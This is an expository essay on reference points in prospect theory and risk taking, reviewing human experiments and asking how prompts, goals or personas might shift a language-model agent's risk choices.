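# Reference Points and Risk Taking in AI Agents

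## What a reference point is and where theories place it

A reference point is the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. A refund of $50 is a gain to a customer who expected nothing and a loss to one who expected $80. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the idea into prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options, and economists have since used it to explain how people buy insurance, sell houses and look for work. Moving the reference point can reverse a person's choice between a safe option and a risky one, even if the payoffs stay the same. AI agents are programs built on language models that can spend money, place trades or manage budgets for their users. Do they also take different risks when someone describes the same payoffs from a different reference point?

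Suppose someone can choose between $40 for sure and a fair coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip pays $50 on average, so anyone who takes the $40 gives up $10 on average to avoid the uncertainty. Economists call a person risk-averse if she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average payoff, risk-seeking if she prefers the gamble, and risk-neutral if she is indifferent. A mildly risk-averse person would still take the flip here because the sure amount is $10 below the average, so taking it does not show that someone is risk-seeking.

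### Final wealth or changes in wealth

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, assigns a utility to each final state of a person's wealth and ranks options by their average utility. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Prospect Theory* (1979), use the term asset integration for the assumption that the chooser adds every possible payoff to what she already owns and compares the totals. For someone with $10,000, the choice above becomes $10,040 for sure against an even chance of $10,100 or $10,000. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common textbook assumption, the flip is worth a sure $49.88 to her, so she takes it over the sure $40.

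Such a person makes the same choice however the options are described. Suppose a friend first gives her $100, then asks her either to return $60 or to flip a coin to decide whether she returns all of it or none. She would again end up with either $10,040 or an even chance of $10,100 or $10,000, so her answer has to be the same.

People do not seem to think about bets in terms of their total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) called it psychologically unrealistic to represent a $20 bet on a fair coin as a move from current wealth W to W + $20 or W − $20, because people think of winning or losing $20. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin calculate that someone with $1 million in lifetime wealth and a standard utility function over that wealth, who turns down an even chance of losing $500 or gaining $550, would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $4,000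 or gaining $100 trillion. Since most people refuse the small bet and nobody would refuse the large one, ordinary wariness about losing $500 must come from something other than the curvature of utility over total wealth.

### The value function

Under prospect theory, people value changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a value function, the curve that turns a gain or loss x into subjective value:

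v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, had each of them compare dozens of gambles with series of sure amounts over three sessions, and took the medians of the individual estimates. The exponent 0.88 makes each further dollar count a little less than the one before, so a gain of $100 has 1.84 times the value of a gain of $50. This favours caution among gains but risk taking among losses, because the second $50 lost hurts less than the first. The loss aversion factor, written λ, is 2.25, so a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. With these numbers, losing $40 (a value of −57.81) slightly outweighs winning $100 (57.54).

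Both parameters come from a small group, and not everyone accepts that losses generally outweigh gains. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Higgins, Kanze and colleagues, 2018) describes cases where people react more strongly to the positive outcome and calls for a critical look at the whole principle. The numbers here are best read as a worked example with reasonable values.

To use the curve, one needs a reference point r. Subtract r from each payoff, take v of each difference, and average the results by their probabilities. With r at $40, the sure sum is no change at all and has value 0. The flip becomes an even chance of gaining $60 (36.71) or losing $40 (−57.81), which averages to −10.55, and the person keeps the $40. The same steps at four reference points give this:

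| Reference point | Value of the sure $40 | Value of the coin flip | Choice | Sure amount worth as much as the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 25.69 | 28.77 | flip | $45.49 |
| $40 | 0 | −10.55 | sure $40 | $34.21 |
| $50 | −17.07 | −19.54 | sure $40 | $38.34 |
| $100 | −82.60 | −64.74 | flip | $54.51 |

The payoffs are the same in every row. As r rises from $0 to $100, the person prefers the flip until r reaches about $5, then the sure sum until about $54, and then the flip again. When r is $50, the person only slightly prefers the sure sum.

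These calculations leave out probability weighting, which in prospect theory means that people treat a 50% chance of a gain as though it were about 42%. Including it would change which option has the higher value only in the row with a reference point of $0, where the sure sum would come out ahead by 25.7 to 24.2. That agrees better with the students in Tversky and Kahneman's study, whose median cash value for this flip was $36.

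### Rules that place the reference point

Prospect theory does not specify where r lies. *Searching for the Reference Point* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, 2017) traces this gap to Markowitz, who wrote in 1952 that he had no formula for the "customary wealth" from which people count their gains and losses. Someone who picks r after seeing the choice can use the theory to explain either answer in the table, so the theory predicts neither. To make predictions, it needs a reference-point rule, which fixes r from things an observer can know before the choice.

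The oldest candidate is current holdings, or the status quo. Here r is whatever the person has when she faces the choice, so in terms of changes r = 0 and she takes the flip. Baillon and colleagues paid everyone in their experiment a guaranteed participation fee, so they counted the fee as holdings and any further winnings as a gain. The rule works less well outside the laboratory. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) gives the counterexample of a merchant who does not feel each sale as a loss of stock but does feel a failed sale as a loss of money.

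A more cautious rule sets the reference point at the security level, which is the highest of the options' lowest payoffs. The lowest payoffs here are $40 and $0, so r = 40, the amount the chooser can guarantee herself. Baillon and colleagues, who call this rule MaxMin, cite a study of medical decisions in which people thought aloud while choosing between a certain number of years of life and a gamble. Most often, people considered how many years the gamble could add to the certain number or take away from it.

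Baillon and colleagues also test a less cautious version of this rule, which takes the lowest of the best outcomes, and another rule that takes the most probable payoff. All three rules give $40 in the $40 choice. They always agree when one option is a sure amount between the gamble's payoffs, so questions in that format cannot distinguish them. A choice between two gambles can separate the first two rules. For example, if one gamble offers an even chance of $100 or nothing and the other offers a 25% chance of $75 and a 75% chance of $25, the security level is $25 and the lowest of the best outcomes is $75.

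Expectations are harder to pin down, because a belief can be turned into a number in more than one way. In the disappointment theories of the 1980s, each option's reference point is its own average payoff. The sure $40 is compared with $40 and scores 0, while the flip is compared with $50 and scores −19.54, so the sure sum scores much higher. Kőszegi and Rabin hold instead that people compare an outcome with what they believed between first turning their attention to the matter and shortly before the outcome. Someone who has long expected $100 and learns five minutes ahead that it will not come still counts it as a loss when the time arrives. If the belief was a definite $50, perhaps because last week's version of the offer paid exactly that, the third row of the table applies and the sure sum scores slightly higher.

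But someone who expects the coin flip expects either $100 or nothing, never $50. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore use the whole distribution of expected results as the reference point. They compare each result she could get with each result she thought possible, and average the comparisons, weighting each by the product of the two probabilities. If she expected the flip and gets a sure $50 instead, she feels a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100, each with a weight of one half. If F is the distribution of what she will get and G is the distribution she expected, the gain-loss part of her utility is the sum of F(x) × G(r) × v(x − r) over all pairs of results x and r.

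Suppose someone had been expecting to take the flip. If she goes through with it, she has a quarter chance of a $100 gain (she wins where she might have lost), a quarter chance of a $100 loss, and a half chance of no difference, which comes to −17.98. If she takes the sure $40, she has an even chance of feeling $40 up or $60 down, which comes to −28.45, so she chooses the flip. But if her reference point is the average of that expectation, $50, she takes the $40. "The expectation is the reference point" therefore can't be used to calculate a choice until someone specifies whether "expectation" means all the possible outcomes with their probabilities or just their average.

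Kőszegi and Rabin's model also includes consumption utility, the value of the money itself regardless of what the person expected. For small sums, the dollar amount can be used as an approximation. Adding it one for one raises the flip's value by 10 more than the sure amount's. This is enough to reverse the narrow result when the reference point is fixed at $50 (30.46 against 22.93), and almost enough at $40 (39.45 against 40). How heavily to weigh gains and losses against the money itself is a substantive assumption, and close results can depend on it.

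People also have expectations about their own behaviour. Kőszegi and Rabin require these expectations to match what the person does, so a plan is an equilibrium only if she would still carry it out once she expects to. In the $40 choice, with consumption utility included, both plans meet this requirement.

- If she expects to take the $40, doing so is worth 40 and switching to the flip 39.45.
- If she expects to flip the coin, doing so is worth 32.02 and switching to the $40 only 11.55.

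They assume that she chooses the self-consistent plan with the higher value, which here is taking the sure $40. Someone who saw her turn down $40 for the flip might still conclude that she likes risk, when she had only come to expect that she would take the flip.

In most experiments people expect to keep what they have, so their expectations are easy to confuse with their current holdings. Kőszegi and Rabin make this point about nearly all the evidence that earlier writers had read as support for the status quo as the reference point.

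A goal can also serve as the reference point, in which case r is the target. Heath and colleagues, in *Goals as Reference Points* (1999), argue that goals produce loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. The online course chapter *Reference dependence* retells one of their examples. Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups. One day Sally aims for 31 and Trish for 39, and both stop, exhausted, at 35. Sally is pleased because she beat her goal, while Trish is not because she missed hers. In the $40 choice, a goal of $100 turns the sure sum into a shortfall of $60 and makes the flip the better option, while a goal of $40 makes the sure sum a success and the flip an unnecessary risk. The idea is older than prospect theory. *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior* (1980) treats both target returns and reference points as variations on the aspiration level,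 which was already an old concept in theories of decision making.

Finally, the reference point may be a past level that adjusts slowly. DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2016), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, set r equal to average income over the previous N periods:

r(t) = [y(t−1) + y(t−2) + … + y(t−N)] / N

Suppose N = 4 and a worker who has long earned $100 a week now earns $40. Her reference point falls to $85 after one week at the lower wage, $70 after two, $55 after three and $40 after four. If somebody offers her the $40 choice in place of a week's wages, the value function implies that she takes the flip after one, two or three weeks and the sure sum after four. Her circumstances have not changed since the drop, but she has got used to them. DellaVigna and colleagues fitted their model to data on unemployed Hungarians and estimated that the average reaches back about six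 months.

Which of these rules people use is a question for experiments, and they may use more than one. Higgins and colleagues suggest that people may hold several reference points at once. An observer needs only the options' payoffs to find the security level, but also needs the probabilities to find an option's own average. Other rules depend on the person's current holdings, earlier beliefs, goals or past income, which an observer who sees only "$40 or a coin flip for $100" cannot work out.

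### Caution with gains, boldness with losses

A popular summary of prospect theory, that gains make people cautious and losses make them bold, fits some of the evidence but is wrong in several places as a general guide to risk taking. It fits Kahneman and Tversky's finding that 80% of respondents chose a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, while 92% took the gamble when the same amounts were losses.

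In the table, both options are pure gains only in the top row, and there the person takes the flip. She is mildly risk-averse in that row, since she would accept any sure amount above $45.49 instead of the flip. She is far more cautious when the reference point is $40, where $34.21 would be enough, mostly because she is loss-averse and the flip could leave her below $40. With a different curve, a person can be more cautious when she faces only gains than when she could also lose. Kőszegi and Rabin give an example with a more sharply bent curve and an even chance of $999,900 or $1,000,100. Their person would pay $19.20 to avoid the risk if her reference point is the lower outcome, but $9.17 if it is the midpoint. If it is the upper outcome, she would want $33.10 to give up the gamble. If it is half a million dollars below the lower outcome, she would pay one cent to avoid the risk. Knowing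 that someone is "in gains" is therefore not much help in predicting her caution without also knowing how far into gains she is and how sharply the curve bends.

People can also be cautious when the best they can do is lose nothing. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a person who has an even chance of having to pay $100 and can insure against it for $55. If she had expected to pay nothing, buying insurance is a sure loss of $55 (−76.51 on the curve above), which is worse than taking her chances (−64.74), so she goes without it. If she had expected to pay the $55, the premium doesn't count as a loss. Going without insurance then gives her an even chance of being $55 better off or $45 worse off than she expected, which has a value of −15.06, so she buys the insurance.

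Attitudes to risk also depend on the size of the probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman found a fourfold pattern: people are risk averse for likely gains and unlikely losses, and risk seeking for likely losses and unlikely gains. Their students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at a median of $14, nearly three times its average payoff, and rated a 5% chance of losing $100 as badly as a sure loss of $8. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. The value function alone cannot produce this pattern. It also requires probability weighting, in which people give small chances more weight than they should, so a test that uses small probabilities will mix the two effects.

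The reference point affects choices about modest sums much more than choices about large ones. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a person faces an even chance of $500,000 or $1,500,000. She would pay between about $128,000 and $136,000 to avoid the risk, whatever fixed amount between $500,000 and $1,500,000 she had expected. At that scale, her choice depends mainly on how useful the money itself is to her.

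### What could set an agent's reference point

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one fragment at a time. Its developers train it first on a vast body of human writing, then on tasks and graded answers. A language-model agent is such a model run in a loop. Software gives the model its instructions, the earlier messages and the results so far. The model writes an action, such as a purchase or a command, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. Everything that affects the agent's decision is either in that text or in habits the model learned in training, so several things could supply a reference point. The prompt might supply one by describing the $40 as money kept or as $60 given up. So might a displayed balance, whether or not it affects the payoffs, or the earlier results in the session, which could act as the slowly adjusting past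 level does in people. A user may state a goal ("finish with at least $100"), or a developer may assign a persona, such as a retired saver or a professional trader. The model may also have learned a customary answer to such questions in training, since human writing contains many of them, some with the textbook answer attached.

A changed answer alone is not enough to tell which of these caused it, or even whether a reference point moved. Suppose an agent takes the sure $40 under one prompt and the flip under another that mentions a goal of $100. Moving the reference point from $40 to $100 would produce this change. But only the flip can reach $100, so an agent that maximises its chance of meeting the goal would also choose it, even with no notion of gain or loss. A persona could cause the same switch by lowering loss aversion. With the reference point still at $40, the agent would choose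 the flip once λ fell below about 1.43. The answer might also have changed even if the prompt had not, because models' outputs are usually partly random.

Varying the sure amount distinguishes some of these explanations. When it is $40, the value function predicts that the agent chooses the flip whether its reference point is $0 or $100. When it is $50, an agent with a reference point of $0 takes the money, but one with a reference point of $100 chooses the flip unless the sure amount is at least about $54.51. An agent that only wants to reach its target refuses even $90. Other explanations are harder to distinguish. An agent with no loss aversion and a reference point fixed at $40 would accept anything above about $47, compared with $45.49 for the loss-averse agent with a reference point of $0. Telling these two apart would take finely spaced offers and many repetitions.

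## Human experiments that move the reference point

### The disease problem

Words alone can move a person's reference point. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between two responses:

- Under Program A, "200 people will be saved".
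- Under Program B, there is a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

A second group read the same story with other options:

- Under Program C, "400 people will die".
- Under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

A and C have the same outcome, and so do B and D. Yet 72% of the 152 students in the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the 155 in the second.

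Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described in different words. The first pair counts the people saved, so it uses gain wording, and the second uses loss wording. The wording gap is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, here 50 percentage points.

Prospect theory explains the gap as a shift in the reference point. "Saved" suggests counting up from 600 deaths, while "die" suggests counting down from 600 people alive. If the curve from the previous section applies to lives, the gamble is worth 88% as much as saving 200 people for sure, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the sure option. When the same options are worded as deaths, the gamble feels 95% as bad as 400 certain deaths, so the theory predicts that people will prefer the gamble. Loss aversion doesn't affect either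 choice, because each version contains only gains or only losses.

Some reference-point rules cannot produce this result. The security level is 200 survivors under either wording, because the sure option guarantees 200 and the gamble guarantees none. Any other rule that uses only the outcomes also gives the same reference point under both wordings, so to explain the disease problem, the reference point has to come from the description.

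The effect has held up, though it is usually smaller than in 1981. Kühberger (1998), in *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions*, combined 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. If choices between two options split evenly overall, changing the wording would shift the share of people choosing the risky option by about 14 percentage points. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, gave the disease problem to more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original and equivalent to a shift of about 27 points.

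Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 4,098 people in 19 countries the choices from the 1979 paper on prospect theory. They replicated most of the original patterns, often in weaker form. The questions mostly compare real gains with real losses, so the results are better evidence for the shape of the value function than for the effects of wording.

### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

David Mandel doubts that the two descriptions mean the same thing. In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean a minimum. Someone who says she has $20 to lend may well have more. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, Program A is better on average than Program B. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, Program C is worse on average than Program D. A person who reads the numbers this way and picks A in one version and D in the other has made two sensible choices, and her reference point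 need not have moved.

Mandel tested this in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014). In two experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the options were worded as "exactly" 200 or 400 and returned when they were worded as "at least" 200 or 400. In a third, he asked people how they had understood the standard wording. Most had read the number as a minimum, and their reading strongly affected the size of the effect.

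Others did not get the same result. The research blog Data Colada reran the problem in 2013 with "exactly" in the options and still found a clear framing effect. In *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation*, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) taught participants that saving 200 of 600 means that 400 die, gave them worked examples, and quizzed them several times before they chose. Participants who had understood the numbers as exact still showed the effect. Mandel seems to be right that many people read the numbers as minimums and that this can widen the gap between the frames, but that reading can't explain the whole effect.

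Chick and colleagues also raise a problem for prospect theory. The theory gives "nobody is saved" a value of zero under gain wording, so deleting that half of the gamble's description should make no difference as long as people know what is missing. In experiments by Reyna and others, the framing effect mostly disappears when the zero half is deleted and grows when only the zero half remains. Reyna's explanation is that people simplify the options to "some people are saved" and "perhaps nobody is saved", and prefer the first, which doesn't require a curved value function. A difference in choices between gain and loss wording therefore shows that the description mattered, but not whether a value function with a moved reference point was responsible.

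A description can also carry information about the speaker. In *Do People Explicitly Make a Frame Choice Based on the Reference Point?*, participants chose whether to describe something as "half full" or "half empty". 40% chose "half full" when the reference point was low, compared with 21% when it was high. Speakers seem to choose words that fit their own reference point at least some of the time, so a listener who draws an inference from the wording may be reasoning well.

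### Six rules compared in Moldova

Baillon and colleagues asked which rule people use to set a reference point when every payoff is an amount of money to be won, without varying the wording. They recruited 139 students and employees at the Technical University of Moldova, paid each 50 lei (about $4), and gave each a one-in-three chance of playing out one of their choices for real. Those who played won 330 lei on average, more than half the country's average weekly wage. Two won about 600 lei, a week's wage.

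Each person made 70 choices between two options with up to four possible payoffs. The options in a pair had similar average payoffs, so that neither was obviously better. Some pairs included a sure amount, some had two gambles with the same worst or best payoff, and in others one gamble's payoffs all lay inside the other's range. For each kind of pair, a computer searched a large set of possible questions for those that overlapped least with one another.

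In one of the 70 choices, the first gamble pays 223 lei with a 45% chance and 416 lei with a 55% chance. The second pays 159 lei (5%), 287 lei (70%) or 544 lei (25%). The six rules disagree about where the reference point lies:

| Rule | Reference point in this choice (lei) | Estimated share of people using the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Current holdings, including the fee | 0 | 30% |
| Security level | 223 | 30% |
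| The option's whole distribution of payoffs | each gamble's own payoffs | 20% |
| Lowest of the best outcomes | 416 | 10% |
| The option's own average | 329 for the first, 345 for the second | 6% |
| Most probable payoff | 287 | 1% |

If only gains and losses count, the value function from the previous section favours the second gamble when the reference point is 0, 223 or 287, and the first when it is 416. A single choice of the second gamble therefore rules out only 416, but across 70 choices the rules predict different patterns of answers.

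To estimate the share of people using each rule, Baillon and colleagues assumed that everyone values an option by its average payoff plus a prospect-theory term for gains and losses. Curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting vary from person to person, but the formula is the same under all six rules, so no rule can fit better just because its curve is more flexible. They then estimated how likely each person was to be using each rule, drawing on the whole group's data to stabilize the estimates for people whose answers were erratic. The shares in the table are medians, so they need not add up to 100%. The larger shares are uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

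For 107 of the 139 people, one rule had at least a 50% probability of being the one they used. About 70% of these people used current holdings or the security level. The remaining 32 may have switched rules from one choice to the next, or used some shortcut outside the model. When the same question came up twice, people gave the same answer 68.7% of the time. The model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices it had not been fitted to, which is close to the rate at which people repeated their own answers.

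In the experiment, loss aversion also varied with the rule people used. It was typically 2.24 among those who used the security level and 0.50 among those who used the lowest of the best outcomes. The second group, optimists who compared everything with a good result, weighed gains twice as heavily as losses.

Only about a fifth of people used the option's own distribution as their reference point, which here represents Kőszegi and Rabin's theory that reference points come from expectations. When Baillon and colleagues removed probability weighting from the expectations models, as in Kőszegi and Rabin's original version, that share fell to 10% and the security level's share rose to 44%. People who made mistakes were also more likely to use expectations. Two of the choices included an option that was better in every respect, and people who turned it down at least once had a 30% chance of using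 the option's own distribution as their reference point, compared with 18% for everyone else.

This is good evidence against one version of the expectations theory. But Kőszegi and Rabin meant that version for decisions with a long wait before the result, such as buying insurance. The people in Moldova saw each gamble for only a few seconds before choosing, so they had no time to get used to the idea of winning 416 lei. Baillon and colleagues also left out goals and earlier choices as possible reference points.

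### Experiments that change what people expect

Ericson and Fuster tested expectations more directly in *Expectations as Endowments* (2011) by giving people different ones and comparing their behavior. They gave students a mug and told some that they had a 10% chance of being allowed to swap it for a pen, and others that they had a 90% chance. Students with the 10% chance were more likely to say they would keep the mug. In a second experiment, students with a high chance of receiving an item asked 20–30% more to give it up than students with a low chance.

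Everyone had the mug from the start, so current holdings cannot explain the difference. Heffetz (2018), in *Are Reference Points Merely Lagged Beliefs Over Probabilities?*, works out what Kőszegi and Rabin's model predicts in such a set-up. Suppose that gains and losses matter as much as the objects themselves and that a loss weighs three times as much as a gain. Someone with a 10% chance of trading then keeps the mug if it is worth at least 50% as much to her as the pen. With a 90% chance, she keeps it only if it is worth at least 67% as much, because she has partly come to expect the pen. If people choose their favourite among the plans they would carry out, the threshold stays at 50% until the chance of trading passes 83%. An experimenter who compared a 20% chance with an 80% chance would therefore find no difference in the threshold, even if the theory were true.

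Heffetz and List (2011), in *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, also tested whether expectations explain people's attachment to things they have just received. According to Heffetz, their set-up and Ericson and Fuster's are equivalent under the theory, but Heffetz and List's results did not support it.

The other main setting for these experiments is work effort. In *Reference Points and Effort Provision*, Abeler, Falk and colleagues (2009) had students in Bonn count the zeros in tables of 150 digits, a task chosen because it is dull and useless. Each correct table added 20 cents to a student's earnings, and students could stop at any time within an hour. Before starting, each student picked one of two sealed envelopes. The card in one said she would be paid what she had earned, and the card in the other said she would be paid a fixed sum, which was €3 for 60 students and €7 for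 another 60. Students didn't open their envelopes until they had finished working.

A worker who cares only about money and effort should ignore the fixed sum of €7. She has a half chance of receiving it whatever she does and a half chance of receiving her earnings, so each table is worth 10 cents to her on average. A worker who half expects the fixed sum has another reason to keep going until she has earned €7, because she risks being disappointed if she receives less. Past €7, each extra table increases what she could lose if the envelope holds the fixed sum. With a loss aversion of 2.25, and equal weight on money and on gains and losses, a table is worth 16.25 cents below €7 and 3.75 cents above it. Many people should therefore stop at exactly €7.

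Some did. Students with the €3 card stopped at €7.37 on average, and those with the €7 card at €9.22.

| Condition | Stopped at exactly €3 | Stopped at exactly €7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of €3 | 15.0% | 3.3% |
| Fixed sum of €7 | 1.7% | 16.7% |

Students might have stopped at these amounts just because the instructions kept repeating them. To check, Abeler and colleagues ran a third group of 60, whose cards read "acquired earnings" and "acquired earnings plus 3 euros". The instructions mentioned €3 just as often, but stopping there no longer reduced a student's possible disappointment. Only 3.3% of this group stopped at €3.

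The design does not single out expectations as the reference point. Baillon and colleagues point out that the security level, the highest payoff a worker can guarantee herself, fits the same data. At each stopping point, the worst she can receive is the lower of her earnings and the fixed sum. The highest of these worst payoffs is the fixed sum, so a cautious worker who never thinks about expectations would also use €3 or €7 as her reference point.

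Later work has given the effort result less support. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including this one and Ericson and Fuster's, with samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. Eleven replicated, and the average effect was 66% of the original size. Heffetz describes the effort result as only weakly replicated, despite the much larger sample. Gneezy, Goette and colleagues (2017), in *The Limits of Expectations-Based Reference Dependence*, also varied what workers expected to earn. They found substantial reversals in effort as expectations changed, whereas the theory predicts that effort moves in only one direction.

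### Why tests of expectations disagree

Heffetz suspects that people need to absorb an expectation before it affects them, and that holding it for a while, as Kőszegi and Rabin's theory requires, is not enough. Outside the laboratory, people usually get used to an expectation over time. In an experiment, someone who reads "you have a 90% chance of trading" and chooses a few minutes later may understand the sentence without having come to expect the trade.

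To help participants understand the chances, he had them take an active part in repeated demonstrations that showed how often each result came up. In two experiments on exchange with 480 people, the results moved towards the theory's prediction. In two on effort, with 127 and 120 people, they did not, even though he tailored the second to the task. He concludes that the table-counting task may be a poor test of the theory. He may be right, but someone who doubts that expectations set reference points could equally conclude that the theory failed one of its two main tests.

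Another possible reason is that people differ in loss aversion. Goette, Graeber and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes and Expectations-Based Reference Points*, show that the theory can predict opposite reactions from different people. A loss-averse student becomes more willing to trade her mug for a pen when she expects to end up with the pen. But a student who enjoys gains more than she minds losses becomes less willing, because expecting the pen makes getting it feel less like a gain. The average effect across both kinds of student could be close to zero even if they all followed the theory.

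The estimates from Moldova suggest that this matters in practice. A quarter of the people there had a loss aversion below about 1.2, and the optimists were well below 1. An effect that is clear in a group with few such people might not appear in a group with more. Measuring each person's loss aversion before testing how they respond to a changed expectation would remove this source of confusion.

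An experiment could test both explanations at once because they lead to different predictions. If people only need to absorb the expectations, longer or more vivid exposure should strengthen the effect among those who are loss-averse. If differences between people are the main problem, sorting them by loss aversion should reveal opposite responses even with a short exposure.

### What others earn

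People may also compare their payoffs with what others earn or with what someone tells them to expect. Terzi, Koedijk and colleagues (2016), in *Reference Point Heterogeneity*, gave 163 students in Tilburg several possible reference points at once. When the students signed up, they learned that experiments of this length at the laboratory paid €12 on average. On the day of the experiment, they received a starting balance and saw how much the experimenter expected them to earn. Some also saw what earlier participants had earned, and others saw what the experimenter expected their peers to earn.

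Each student then chose, for each of 60 coin flips, between the flip and eight different sure amounts. If a level serves as a reference point, a sure amount just above it should be unusually attractive. Terzi and colleagues looked for this jump in attractiveness at each level, separately for each student.

In the sessions that showed students the earnings of earlier participants, 34% of students showed a jump both at those earnings and at the laboratory average. Another 22% responded only to the experimenter's expectation of them, 15% only to the laboratory average, and 8% only to the earlier participants' earnings. About 18% responded to none of these. In the sessions that showed peers' expected earnings instead, 62% responded only to the laboratory average, and nobody responded to the peers' expected earnings.

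The laboratory average clearly had some influence, but it is hard to say which rule this supports. The average is a comparison with other people, but it is also what a student could reasonably have expected to earn since she signed up, so it fits Kőszegi and Rabin's idea too. An earlier paper by the same four authors, *Reference Point Formation* (Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues), adds to the doubt. It reports that the status quo was the most common reference point, followed by the experimenter's stated expectation and then by the expected earnings of peers. It also reports that a change in income could affect reference points, but in the 2016 paper a surprise bonus worth half the starting balance made no significant difference to which levels students used.

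The method also has a weakness. In the 2016 experiment, 38% of students valued nearly every flip at the same percentage of its average payoff, which requires no reference point within the range of payoffs offered. But the test placed only 18% to 27% of students in the "none" group, so it must have classified some of the students who used a fixed percentage as having a reference point.

People's feelings about others' earnings do not always change their behavior. Maus, Montero and Sefton (2023) showed workers how much a peer had earned before they started a task. Workers remembered the amount and were less satisfied with their own pay when the peer had earned more, but this did not change how hard they worked.

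### Risk after a win or a loss

Earlier wins and losses can also affect a choice, even when they are irrelevant to it. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson studied this in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* (1990), and Thaler later included three of their questions in his memoir *Misbehaving* (2015). The last two columns of the table add what the value function predicts, first if the reference point stays where it was before the win or loss, and then if it moves to the person's current position.

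| Just before | The choice | Share who gambled | Prediction from the old reference point | Prediction from the new one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won $30 | No change, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 70% | No change, by a hair | No change |
| Lost $30 | No change, or an even chance of winning or losing $9 | 40% | Gamble, by a hair | No change |
| Lost $30 | $10 for sure, or a one-third chance of $30 | 60% | Gamble | $10 for sure |

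The first row shows the house-money effect, named after gamblers who take more risks with money they have just won from the casino. Someone who is $30 up and still counts from where she began can lose $9 and remain ahead. Loss aversion therefore does not apply, and the value function gives gambling and refusing almost the same value. If she had already got used to the $30, the theory predicts that she would firmly refuse. With the old reference point, the theory comes much closer to explaining why 70% gambled, but does not fully explain it.

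The third row shows the break-even effect. A person who is $30 down can get back to zero if she wins the gamble, but the sure $10 leaves her $20 short. Most people took the gamble. In the second row, the gamble cannot get anyone back to zero, and most people declined it.

No single rule fits all three rows. Thaler and Johnson suggest that people subtract a new loss from an earlier win, which makes the loss hurt less, but do not combine a new loss with an earlier one. After people lose $30, losing another $9 hurts as much as it would have otherwise, and they become cautious unless they have a chance to win back the whole loss.

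Researchers disagreed for years about whether losses make people take more or less risk. In *The Realization Effect* (2016), Alex Imas offers a way to reconcile the two views by distinguishing paper losses, in an account that is still open, from realised losses, where the money has changed hands. People take more risk after a paper loss and less after realising the same loss.

In the main experiment, participants could put money in each of four rounds into a gamble with a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake. Because the chance of winning was small, most people had lost money by the end of the third round. Some participants then had to hand over what they had lost so far, while others carried on without paying. Those who had paid put less into the last round, and those who had not yet paid their losses put in more.

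Reference points can explain this if we also assume that settling an account moves the reference point to the new balance. Suppose someone is $6 down and can stake $1 on the gamble. A win gives her a net $6, which would bring her back to even. If she has not yet settled the loss, staying $6 down has a value of −10.89 on the value function. The gamble, with a one-in-six chance of breaking even and a five-in-six chance of being $7 down, has a value of −10.39, so she takes it. If she has handed over the $6 and starts again from zero, the same gamble has a value of −1.07 and refusing it has a value of 0, so she stops.

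The distinction between settled and unsettled losses also helps interpret Thaler and Johnson's questions, since "you have just lost $30" does not make clear which kind of loss is meant. Some people may have treated the loss as final and others as money they could still win back. In Imas's explanation, a displayed loss makes people take risks only if the account is still open and the gamble offers a realistic chance of recovering the loss.

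### Testing one rule against another

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from designs in which several rules give the same reference point. The fixed sum in the Bonn experiment is both an expectation and a security level, and the laboratory average in Tilburg is both an expectation and a social comparison. In a sequence of bets, the balance on the screen may show current holdings, the result of earlier luck and the distance left to a goal.

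An experimenter who only wants to know where the reference point is can sometimes design the choices so that different rules for setting it give the same result. Baillon and colleagues suggest that, when choices involve both gains and losses, each choice should include an option whose worst outcome is zero. The reference point is then zero both for people who use the security level and for people who use their current holdings.

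To find out which rule people use, an experimenter has to vary the candidate levels independently. Rees-Jones and Wang, in *An Approach to Testing Reference Points*, propose a general test based on a property of prospect theory. If every payoff and the reference point go up by $10, the gains and losses stay the same, so the choice should too. An experimenter can therefore vary the payoffs and a candidate level separately and check whether their effects on choice cancel out. The test does not require a particular curve, and it allows people to differ in loss aversion.

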